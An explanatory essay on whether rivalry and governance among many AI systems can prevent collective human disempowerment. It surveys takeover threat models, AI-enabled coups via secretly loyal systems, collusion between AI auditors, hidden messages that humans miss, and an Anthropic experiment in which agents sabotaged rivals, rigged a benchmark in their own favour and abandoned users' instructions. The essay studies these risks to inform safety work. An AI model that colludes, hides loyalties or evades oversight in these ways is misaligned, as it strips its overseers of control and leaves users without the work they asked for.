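# Can governance of many competing AI systems prevent collective human disempowerment?

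## What the question means: many AI systems, governance and human disempowerment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Some people fear that AI agents could one day take away humanity's ability to steer its own future. Others reply that no single system will be able to do this as long as many systems of comparable strength exist and laws, institutions and taxes constrain all of them. This reply leaves open whether many systems could disempower humanity together.

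Much of the debate concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals and behavior match what humans want from it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these humans may be the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. A system aligned with its owner can therefore still harm everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also apply the word to economies and states, and argue that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not by themselves keep a society aligned with its people.

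In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the people who control them, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one group that controls AI, can overrule all others. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the extreme unipolar case, a "singleton", as a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could stop arms races, but if it turned bad, so would the whole civilisation. A large population of independent agents would also qualify as a singleton if they had all come to accept the same values or if they enforced one moral code on each other. The number of AI systems therefore does not determine which kind of world they make up, since even ten thousand systems with separate owners amount to a unipolar world if they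 act as one.

People who put their hope in a multipolar world usually rely on a balance of power, in which each party holds back because the others could together defeat it. Governance is the wider set of arrangements meant to keep many AI systems within bounds. It includes checks between AI systems, such as one inspecting another's work, and laws on property, contract and liability, which courts, regulators and auditors enforce. These laws might also apply in an agent economy, a market in which AI agents trade goods, services or tasks with one another. Governance also includes taxes, which work through prices. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others, so whoever causes the harm pays for it.

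The question is already practical. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have released models of similar strength. Agents also work in large groups. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies and governments are now deciding how much authority to give such groups, though no one has yet shown that agents could threaten human control as a whole.

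### Why AI systems can gain power without humans losing it

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what it means for AI systems to gain power and for humans to lose it, and under what conditions the first would lead to the second. For AI systems, he adopts the definition of power in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Examples include money and control over computing or energy generation.

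On the human side Bales separates three losses:

- **Domination**: AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans, which means that they can get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Power over someone can be legitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train, but does it with their consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation**: people lose the capacity to build a decent life, for instance to get food and shelter or to form social ties.
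- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humans will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain it. Bales points out that the argument that they will uses "power" in two senses. Its first premise, that whatever power one party gains another must lose, is true of illegitimate power over others but not of power to achieve things. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more with their lives as well. The second premise is that AI systems will gain power, and the usual reason to expect them to seek it is that money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to achieve things, which they can gain without humans losing any.

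AI systems might seek power over humans in order to use their labour or to avoid being switched off. Bales argues that this would require the systems' capabilities to fall in a middle range, the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable systems could not subdue humans, while more capable ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The argument that AI systems would seek power for these reasons is also strongest if force serves them better than trade. That is doubtful, since humans could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled and, in a multipolar world, could ally with some systems against others.

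AI systems may also disempower people without coercion, by acquiring land, energy and factories and leaving too little for humans. How much they would take depends on their goals. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use any amount.

Bales concludes that the matter is unsettled. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment would be fairly strong if AI systems became far more capable than humans and pursued unlimited goals, but he finds the existing arguments for those premises speculative. He does not analyze in depth how many AI systems would interact, which he says would need a separate paper. In his notes, he grants that many systems with modest goals might together strip humans of resources, as locusts strip a field. He also accepts that a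 coalition of systems might sign a binding contract to seize control for the benefit of all its members, though he thinks this scenario depends on strong assumptions about what AI systems could do and how well they could coordinate.

Carlsmith treats the number of AI systems as secondary to whether practically all humans permanently and collectively lose power, to one system or to many. He notes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world. The comparison shows that a group can lose power without being beaten by a single ruler. It is a weaker guide to how likely this is for humans, because chimpanzees never designed the humans who displaced them, wrote laws for them or had a way to switch them off.

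### How disempowerment differs from extinction, poverty and rule by a few

Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer what happens to it, whether or not anyone intended the loss. This comes closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if humans have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Even extensive delegation does not qualify on its own, because people routinely hand decisions to others and keep the ability to take them back. They can do so without supervising every action or understanding every component.

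Extinction is a separate outcome, since a disempowered humanity might be numerous and healthy. But extinction would also end human influence. Bales observes that one safeguard against extinction is that people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions, and that this safeguard disappears when decisions pass to AI systems that have no concern for human welfare.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans keep considerable wealth but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Both count as disempowerment here, but poverty alone does not, because people in a poor country may still be able to change its laws and economic policy.

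Bales describes an extreme version of the wealthy case, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this amounts to disempowerment. Under the definition above, the answer depends largely on why the AI systems leave the Earth alone. In one variant, humans hold weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. This gives them leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm it, and they still steer their own affairs. In another variant, the AI systems have some minimal concern for human welfare. If nothing else protects people, they keep their society only as long as that concern lasts.

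Rule by a few humans is a separate case. A small group might use AI to seize power from everyone else, but humans would still decide where civilisation goes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. Most people under such a regime might consider it about as bad as rule by machines, but the remedies differ. Rule by a tyrant who depends on AI systems for every order he gives may also be a temporary stage on the way to full disempowerment.

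### Coalition, collusion and competition

Disempowerment is collective when many AI systems cause it together and no single one could have caused it alone. It can happen in three ways, which differ in how much the systems have to agree on.

*Coalition.* A coalition is a group of parties that act together for a shared gain, by open or tacit agreement. Suppose that AI systems from five companies run a continent's ports, power grids and payment networks. They agree on a date, stop all service that morning, and resume it only after governments sign away the right to switch them off. Bales thinks the plausibility of something like this depends on whether AI systems can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have something to offer an alliance, and whether the systems have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people.

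AI systems *collude* when they cooperate against the interest of those they serve, although humans set them up to compete with or check one another. Suppose a hospital group uses one company's agent to approve treatments and another company's agent to audit the approvals. The auditing agent passes doubtful cases because an audit without objections closes sooner. The approving agent learns to write its files in the form that passes most easily, and it stops contesting the auditor's mistakes. Insurers and regulators adopt similar pairs of agents. After ten years every report is clean and no human knows how the decisions are made, though no agent sought to rule anyone. If both agents instead ran on the same model and overlooked the same mistake, this would be a *correlated failure*. Such a failure is an error that many systems make at once because they share a model, training data or a situation.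 An auditor built on a different model might well have caught the mistake.

Competition can lead people to give up control even when every AI system does what its owner asks. Suppose a shipping company employs a manager who approves each contract. Its rival lets an AI system sign contracts alone, answers customers within seconds and takes a third of the business, so the company lets its manager go. Ports, banks and insurers do the same. When parliament later tries to bring back human approval, it finds that the country's firms would fail within a year against foreign competitors, and it gives up. *Gradual Disempowerment* is named for slow processes like this, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money.

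Other classifications differ slightly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust. The strike at the ports is an example of active loss of control, and the shipping story is an example of passive loss. The hospital case is both, because the agents undermine the audit while the clean reports persuade people to delegate more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, meaning that it is not caused by a single agent or defining event.

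A coalition has to coordinate, so investigators might find its messages, but in the shipping story there is no plot to find. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. A safeguard against one route may also increase the risk from the other. Dividing AI systems among more owners probably makes a coalition harder to arrange, but it also adds competitors.

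### Two hard cases

A population might live on dividends from AI-run companies, and everyone might have a good house, excellent medical care and plenty of free time. But if nobody, alone or with others, could change any rule, including those on taxes, land and the dividends themselves, these people would be wholly disenfranchised, though not incapacitated in Bales's sense. If they also had no way to regain that power, the definition would count them as disempowered. They would have lost something that matters even if they had all they wanted, because they would have it only as long as the systems running the companies kept providing it, and no one could make those systems start again if they stopped. Their having all they want does count somewhat against a different claim, that such a life would be bad. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that deciding which forms of influence matter takes a normative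 judgment, and Bales mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is always undesirable.

Citizens could vote in fair elections for parliaments that pass real laws, yet fail to change what AI-run firms do. The firms might move the regulated activity abroad, comply only on paper, or supply the analysis parliament uses to judge their compliance. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. In this case voters can still decide, but their interventions have no effect, and if the firms write the reports, voters can no longer sense what is going on either. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in states run largely by AI, where humans might nominally hold sovereignty and vote while the important decisions no longer depend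 on them.

Ordinary evasion of the law does not meet the definition, because voters keep most of their influence when one industry escapes its regulator. The test is whether voters can still take some effective step, such as closing the firms, cutting off their electricity or staffing a regulator with people who can check the reports. This may be hard to tell in practice, because the economy can grow and voter turnout can be high even after voters have lost that ability. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they offer no calibrated scale and no threshold below which agency counts as lost.

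## Rivalry among AI systems as a protection for humans

The hope that a balance of power among AI systems will keep humans safe rests on four premises:

1. No AI system can overpower all the others.
2. The others notice a bid for control in time to stop it.
3. They have reason to oppose it.
4. Their opposition leaves humans safe.

The first three concern only what AI systems do to each other. The fourth, which is the hardest to support, has to connect that behavior to human safety.

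### The case for many AI systems

The fullest statement of the case is probably the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book about voluntary cooperation. It treats civilisation as a kind of superintelligence, because markets and institutions combine the knowledge of many specialists who need not share a goal. The chapter proposes admitting AI systems to this civilisation as new participants instead of building one supreme system with the right values. A participant that is small compared with the rest achieves more by cooperating with others than by acting alone, so it has an interest in preserving the rules that make cooperation possible. On this view, nobody needs to settle each AI system's ultimate goals, because even a system that seeks ever more resources does no harm if it can get them only by offering something in return.

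The chapter's main precedent is the US Constitution. Its framers gave officials no more power than their work required and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. James Madison reasoned that neither rulers nor ruled are angels, so a constitution has to let the government control the governed and make it control itself. The Foresight Institute sees this as an early response to an alignment problem, since Madison tried to limit the damage any ruler could do rather than find a ruler with the right values.

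The analogy to the US government supports dividing power among AI systems more strongly than it supports expecting humans to benefit. The people who run its branches live under the laws they make and depend on citizens for votes, taxes and soldiers, so citizens usually benefit when Congress blocks a president who oversteps. AI systems that check each other might not depend on humans in any of these ways. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that AI offers less precedent than was available to designers of human institutions, who could draw on political history and knowledge of human nature.

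*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay that presents the institute's research grants, makes the more modest claim that people have neglected the dangers of a single AI power. That power could fix its values permanently. Control over it would be so valuable that ruthless people would fight their way to the top, and one accident or successful attack could compromise everything. A single organisation would also test its AI systems less thoroughly than a field of competitors would, so a deceptive system would have a better chance of passing. The essay also lists dangers of a multipolar world, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology and cyberweapons to more people, the constant risk that some system will attempt a takeover, and traps in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. It does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is and concludes only that the multipolar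 world might be the lesser evil.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems to expect, offer a probabilistic argument that many systems could be safer for humanity than one. Suppose that every new advanced AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, the survivor has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a hundred systems survive, about ten will be aligned, and these might be enough to protect humanity. This works only if the alignment of each system is largely independent of the others. If all developers use similar training methods and the methods fail, all hundred systems may be misaligned. The ten aligned systems would also have to withstand the other ninety.

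### The danger of one centre of control

Much of the appeal of having many competing AI systems comes from the danger that a small group could seize power with AI that nobody else can match. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this danger for AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that restraint.

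Leaders might replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. For example, a head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders, and a rushed procurement might not settle what the robots should do when those orders conflict with the law. An AI system might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could have AI systems build such a loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to each later generation until the armed forces bought a system that had it. Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the strongest models to themselves, and by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies.

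These risk factors reinforce one another. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a centralised US project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. They hide a loyalty to him in all future systems, which pass every security test because no outside organisation has comparable AI. He eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup through military AI:

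- The armed forces deploy systems whose command structure puts one person's orders above the law.
- They unknowingly deploy systems with a secret loyalty.
- A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else disables some military systems and seizes others.
- A group secretly builds an automated force of its own, which it could do even if the state's forces had not deployed any autonomous systems.

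Coup plotters would not need the whole military, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Advanced AI could also help with more conventional seizures of power, for example by finding gaps in constitutional safeguards or producing propaganda.

Forethought argues that if everyone had access to the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check and a small group would struggle to take over a country. It recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent parties, that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. But it warns that a serious risk remains even with several companies of similar strength, because an executive or official could exploit a position inside one of them. Power in a country with five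 AI companies is less balanced than it seems if all the AI systems in each company obey one person.

A successful coup could also lead to the disempowerment of all humans. Forethought warns that the plotters might unwittingly rely on misaligned AI systems, which could later seize power from them.

### Could one AI system overpower the rest?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this question as a race between an attacker and a defender. The first powerful AI system tries to disable its rival permanently, and the second tries to prepare a defence before that happens. Let *L* be the lag between the start of the first system's development and the start of the second's. Let *A* be the time the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack once it has developed, and *D* the time the second needs to prepare its defence. The model assumes that both take equally long to develop, so development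 time cancels out, and a single system remains if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 12 days and a defence takes 5, but the second system is 10 days behind. Its defence is ready on day 15, three days too late, even though defending is faster than attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give an example in which someone expects a lag of months, while attack and defence each take days. With the probabilities they assign, the chance that only one system survives is at least 92%.

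That figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The model has only two AI systems, assumes that the first attacks as soon as it can, and rules out bargaining. An attacker with ten rivals would have to disable all of them before any had a defence, which seems considerably harder. The model is still useful because it shows that having several AI systems of roughly similar ability is not enough to protect humans. Protection depends on how far the others lag behind the leader relative to the time an attack takes.

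The lag depends partly on how concentrated the AI industry becomes. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could. AI models are expensive to train and cheap to run, which suggests such a market. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes similar pressures, including scarce data and talent and the rising computation used for leading models, which grew 4.1-fold a year over the previous 15 years. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that one or a few firms already dominate parts of the AI supply chain.

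Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They accept that building the world's best model is very expensive, but argue that it is cheap to build one just as good about six months later. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that others can now build a model of the same quality for about $5 million.

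They give two reasons to expect competitors to keep up with the leader. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, so it would fall to an eighth after two years. Each further improvement at the frontier also takes disproportionately more computation, so a competitor can get close to the leader for much less money.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the company with the most users will keep extending its lead. A social network becomes more valuable to its users as others join, but AI progress depends less on the number of users. Since late 2024, much of it has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on customer data, though companies could in principle use that data to improve their models too. Newcomers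 can also overtake a leader, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017.

This is good evidence that customers will have a choice of AI models, but weaker evidence for a balance of power. An AI system six months behind the leader may be adequate for writing contracts, but in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's model it loses if the leader can mount an attack in less than six months. The leading companies are closer together than that, and Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in recent years. They might not stay close once AI research is automated, which Forethought expects could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Forethought also points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them,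 so the leader's advantage may be larger than it appears from the products on sale.

Goldstein and Salib limit their claim to the market for AI models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, but leave open whether this will last. Ten rival developers that all depend on one chip manufacturer would be vulnerable to whoever controls it. Companies without market power can also have a great deal of power of other kinds. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four AI companies are immensely powerful despite profit margins of about 1%.

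Governments may keep the field divided for their own reasons. Chatham House argues that security concerns and high defence spending could help smaller countries develop their own AI industries, making it harder for one or two parties to dominate. But governments might also merge competing projects into a single national one, as some people in the United States have already proposed. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggests that a multipolar world could give way to a unipolar one within decades or centuries, which would help explain why Bostrom's book concentrates on a single ruler. The Foresight Institute concedes that its scheme can fail if one participant becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

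### Would the others notice in time, and would they resist?

In a world with many AI systems, competitors have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's products, and the wider public often finds flaws that a company's own testers miss. A comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that humans could trust a debate between two AI systems more if the systems had unrelated designs, because they would be less likely to collude in deceiving their audience.

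But a bid for control may look like ordinary business until it is nearly complete. A secretly loyal system can behave perfectly for years, and auditors whose own AI is weaker than the company's may find nothing wrong. Forethought's 2025 report noted that companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A gradual bid might be even harder to recognise. If an AI system buys a power station every month, it is not obvious which purchase should alarm its rivals.

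Humans may also depend on AI systems to tell them what is happening. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but it could talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers did not understand the remark, but a second AI system worked out the news from it. AI monitors might therefore notice what people miss, but people would have to rely on them to report it.

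Most AI systems, even misaligned ones, would have a strong reason to oppose a takeover, because a single ruler could switch them off or take their resources. For example, a system that cared only about one company's profits would still have reason to stop a competitor's system from seizing the company's factories. Shared property rights might strengthen this interest by giving each system more to lose.

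But resisting an attacker uses up resources, and a system that doesn't resist benefits just as much if the others win. Each might wait for the rest to act until it is too late. The attacker could also offer some of its rivals a share of the gains, which is why Eric Drexler's work on preventing collusion matters to this argument.

Rivals can also be too ready to resist. The Foresight Institute warns of *first-strike instability*, in which a state that expects another to gain permanent control through AI has reason to attack while it still can, possibly with nuclear weapons. Even if such a takeover was never technically possible, war could still break out if enough people in power believed it was.

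### What rivalry could cost humans

Humans might be useful allies in a world of competing AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans to small states, which can exert influence by joining coalitions. A comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that humans could tip a conflict between two AI systems even if they couldn't defeat either alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could instead become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems. Their tentative preference for a multipolar world depends on how common lasting conflict would be.

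Peaceful competition could also be dangerous. In a chapter on multipolar outcomes in his book *Superintelligence*, which a reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom considers a world in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property strongly. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. All income would go to the owners of capital, including the AI systems themselves, and people who owned capital would become very rich. No AI system in this world attacks anyone, and a balance of power between them would not protect a person who owns only their labour. Bostrom's prediction depends on its conditions, and governments could change at least two of them by regulating more or by taxing and redistributing the income.

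Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment on how competing AI agents treat each other and the people they work for, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

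With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own and tried to shut each other out, often with increasing aggression. Anthropic classified the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, locking out the others; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the conflict never settled. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the experiment, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle within the four hours.

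Encouragingly, the Mythos 5 agents nearly always stopped fighting without anyone making them do so. In many truces across the experiment, the agents also cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene. But Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. It also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The setting favoured attack, since the agents had enough control over the shared computer to lock each other out. Competition between three equally capable agents did not reliably prevent one of them from winning by force.

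Some of the truces worked against the users. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran fastest. One agent privately looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but the agents themselves chose how to decide between them, which is more worrying. If AI systems settled larger disputes this way, they could keep the peace among themselves while humans lost their say in the terms.

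The experiment is limited evidence about a balance of power between independent AI systems. The three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made both their initial suspicion and their eventual agreement more likely. They were also competing over a piece of software, with far less at stake than in a struggle over weapons or energy.

### Two blocs that deter each other perfectly

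Suppose two blocs of AI systems control most of the world's power stations, factories and weapons, and neither cares about humans or needs anything from them. Each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can overpower the other. Each also watches the other closely enough to notice an attempt, and has every reason to resist it. The first three premises of the argument are therefore true, but nothing yet protects humans.

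Each bloc might stop the other from taking the land and energy that humans still hold, because the gain would upset the balance between them. Small states between great powers have sometimes survived for this reason. But the blocs could preserve the balance just as well by dividing the land and energy evenly. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in stages between 1772 and 1795, partly to prevent any one of them from gaining too much, and the Polish state disappeared.

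Humans could not count on tipping the balance either. Their support would matter in a close fight, but neither bloc expects a fight, and a small contribution to one side would change nothing. If humans became strong enough to tip it, both blocs would have a reason to disarm them.

The outcome could be different if one bloc cared about humans and treated an attack on them as an attack on itself. The other bloc would then leave humans alone for fear of retaliation. Humans would be safe for as long as the first bloc kept caring about them and stayed strong enough to make the threat credible.

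## When AI systems would form a coalition against humans

Two blocs that divide up what humans own have formed a coalition, at least on that matter. To make such a deal, AI systems would need a shared gain, a way to communicate, promises that each side can believe, and an agreement on how to split the gain. They would also need to act in secret or too fast for humans to respond. Human conspirators need the same things, but AI systems would find some of them easier and others harder.

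### What a coalition needs

AI systems with different goals could still form a coalition. Suppose one AI system exists to produce steel and another to prove theorems. Both need electricity and both fail if humans shut them down, so each might prefer an even chance of controlling everything to a high chance of shutdown. They have nothing to agree on only when one system's gain is exactly the other's loss. But many AI systems lack this shared interest, because a system whose task ends with its next answer gains little from holding power next year. Systems that own property might also avoid robbing humans because doing so could set a precedent for robbing them.

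AI systems can exchange messages much faster than people can read them, and can hide meanings in ordinary text, but humans own most of the channels and can record everything that passes through them. Copies of one model may not need a channel at all. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts an old argument that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Each could then count on the other without communicating. The paper calls it controversial to claim that similar minds are enough for this, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that philosophers have mostly discussed exact copies and treated merely similar agents only informally. Two agents that run the same model with different instructions and histories are merely similar. So were the three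 agents in Anthropic's experiment, and they began by sabotaging each other.

AI systems might have their greatest advantage over people in making credible promises. People rely on reputation, courts and family ties because they can't directly check a partner's intentions. An AI system could in principle let a partner inspect its code. But the partner would still have to know that the same code will run tomorrow, and developers often retrain or replace their models.

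AI systems also lack the lasting identity that humans have. The online post *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that the copies of ChatGPT were identical and did not persist independently. A copy that runs for ten minutes cannot collect a reward next year or suffer later for breaking its word, so the repeated dealings that keep human partners honest would not restrain it. But if it cares about what later copies achieve, a promise to one copy is as good as a promise to all of them.

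AI systems could divide the gain more easily if they can build a joint successor that pursues a fixed mixture of their goals. Dividing it could be harder if they grow at very different rates. A partner that is slightly stronger today may be ten times stronger in a year and take everything, so a weaker system that foresees this has a reason to side with humans instead.

Each person who joins a conspiracy is one more who might confess. Copies of one model are less varied, so probably either all of them would stay silent or the plot would fail at once. Humans can also test AI systems with thousands of fake invitations to conspire, and a system that cannot tell these from real offers takes a great risk by accepting one. Secrecy could matter less to a coalition that acts quickly. A coalition that acts through computer networks might finish within minutes, but one that needs new factories or weapons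 would have to hide them for months.

### Programs that can read each other

Game theory shows why reading a partner's code could matter so much. Suppose two AI systems audit each other, and each can report the other's misconduct or keep quiet about it. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 2. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other system does, reporting raises a system's own payoff by 1, so both report, even though each would get more if both kept quiet. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists usually consider its outcome bad, but here it protects humans, because cooperation between the auditors would mean colluding to hide misconduct.

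Now suppose each side chooses a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before it acts. In a *program equilibrium*, neither side could do better by choosing a different program while the other side's program stays the same. One possible program stays silent if the other program is identical to it and reports otherwise. If both sides use it, each gets 2. If one side switches to any other program, the other side's program reports it, and the side that switched gets at most 1. Silence is therefore stable even if the two never meet again and no court enforces their deal. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that this cooperation is brittle, because a trivial change to one program, such as an added comment, makes the two programs different and ends the cooperation.

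Barasz and colleagues found programs without this weakness. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to wait for the other. The answer comes in two steps:

1. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot would find its condition satisfied, so both would in fact cooperate.
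2. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if a formal system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", it can prove the statement itself. Applied to the first step, this means that a proof that both cooperate exists.

Given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. Neither can be cheated as long as the formal system proves only true statements. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Humans would gain little from either kind of program because they have no code to show. A human who promised to cooperate unconditionally would be in the same position as the program that always cooperates, which PrudentBot exploits.

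Real AI systems are large neural networks, and nobody can yet prove much about how one will behave by inspecting it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about each other's code. Each program receives the probability that it faces each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. Eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma in a simulated population where programs that earned more became more common. When programs could read each other fully, mutual defection remained a possible equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With partial information, cooperation generally increased as programs had more information about each other, except in narrow ranges where they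 had very little.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that this effect disappears if each side can swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. The only stable outcomes in pure strategies are then those of the ordinary game, so the two auditors report each other again. An auditor cannot solve this problem merely by observing its partner in tests, since the partner may behave well in tests and differently when it matters.

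These results concern a toy game, and the proof searches are so long that the researchers proved what the programs would do instead of running them. Still, the results suggest a practical difficulty, because a method that lets humans verify what a model will do might also let AI systems trust each other. When a developer publishes a model's inner workings, outside researchers can check it for hidden goals, but other AI systems can study it too.

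### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI systems would not inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that people can get reliable work from systems they do not trust if they arrange the work so that the systems do not benefit from colluding. In his scheme, competing models propose plans, and humans choose among them with help from other models that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the plans in small steps, while separate systems monitor budgets and results and report to humans.

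Suppose a model designs a chemical plant and hides a dangerous flaw in it. Ten AI critics examine the design, each trained differently and rewarded for exposing faults. They cannot identify the other critics, or communicate with them or the designer. Each critic gives one answer, and the operator then restarts it with no memory of the case, so the designer cannot reward it later for staying silent. A single objection would expose the flaw, so the designer needs all ten to stay silent about it.

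If each of ten critics had an independent 80% chance of going along, all ten would do so only about 11% of the time. If they were copies of one model and always chose alike, all ten would go along 80% of the time. Drexler accepts that copies can support each other's deceptions, and he recommends counting several copies as one source of information for some purposes. Different models are also less independent than they seem, since developers train many of them on much of the same text.

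Drexler thinks good engineers would adopt most of these measures anyway, because varied proposals and independent criticism improve results. That seems right for a plant design, but less so for agents that do long office tasks, which are more useful if they remember earlier work and can talk freely. Companies would have to give up some convenience, and they may not do so unless they already worry about collusion.

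His argument also applies better to a designed team than to a world of independent AI systems. In the chemical plant, the conspiracy fails unless everyone joins, but a coalition trying to seize power needs only enough members to win. Each additional AI system is therefore a possible recruit as well as a possible informer.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, thinks that governance of competing AI systems will fail once the systems become capable enough. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligent systems with different goals. He expects the systems to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join agreements that depend on such reasoning. The systems could reach these agreements without seeing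 each other's code, by reasoning about what it probably contains.

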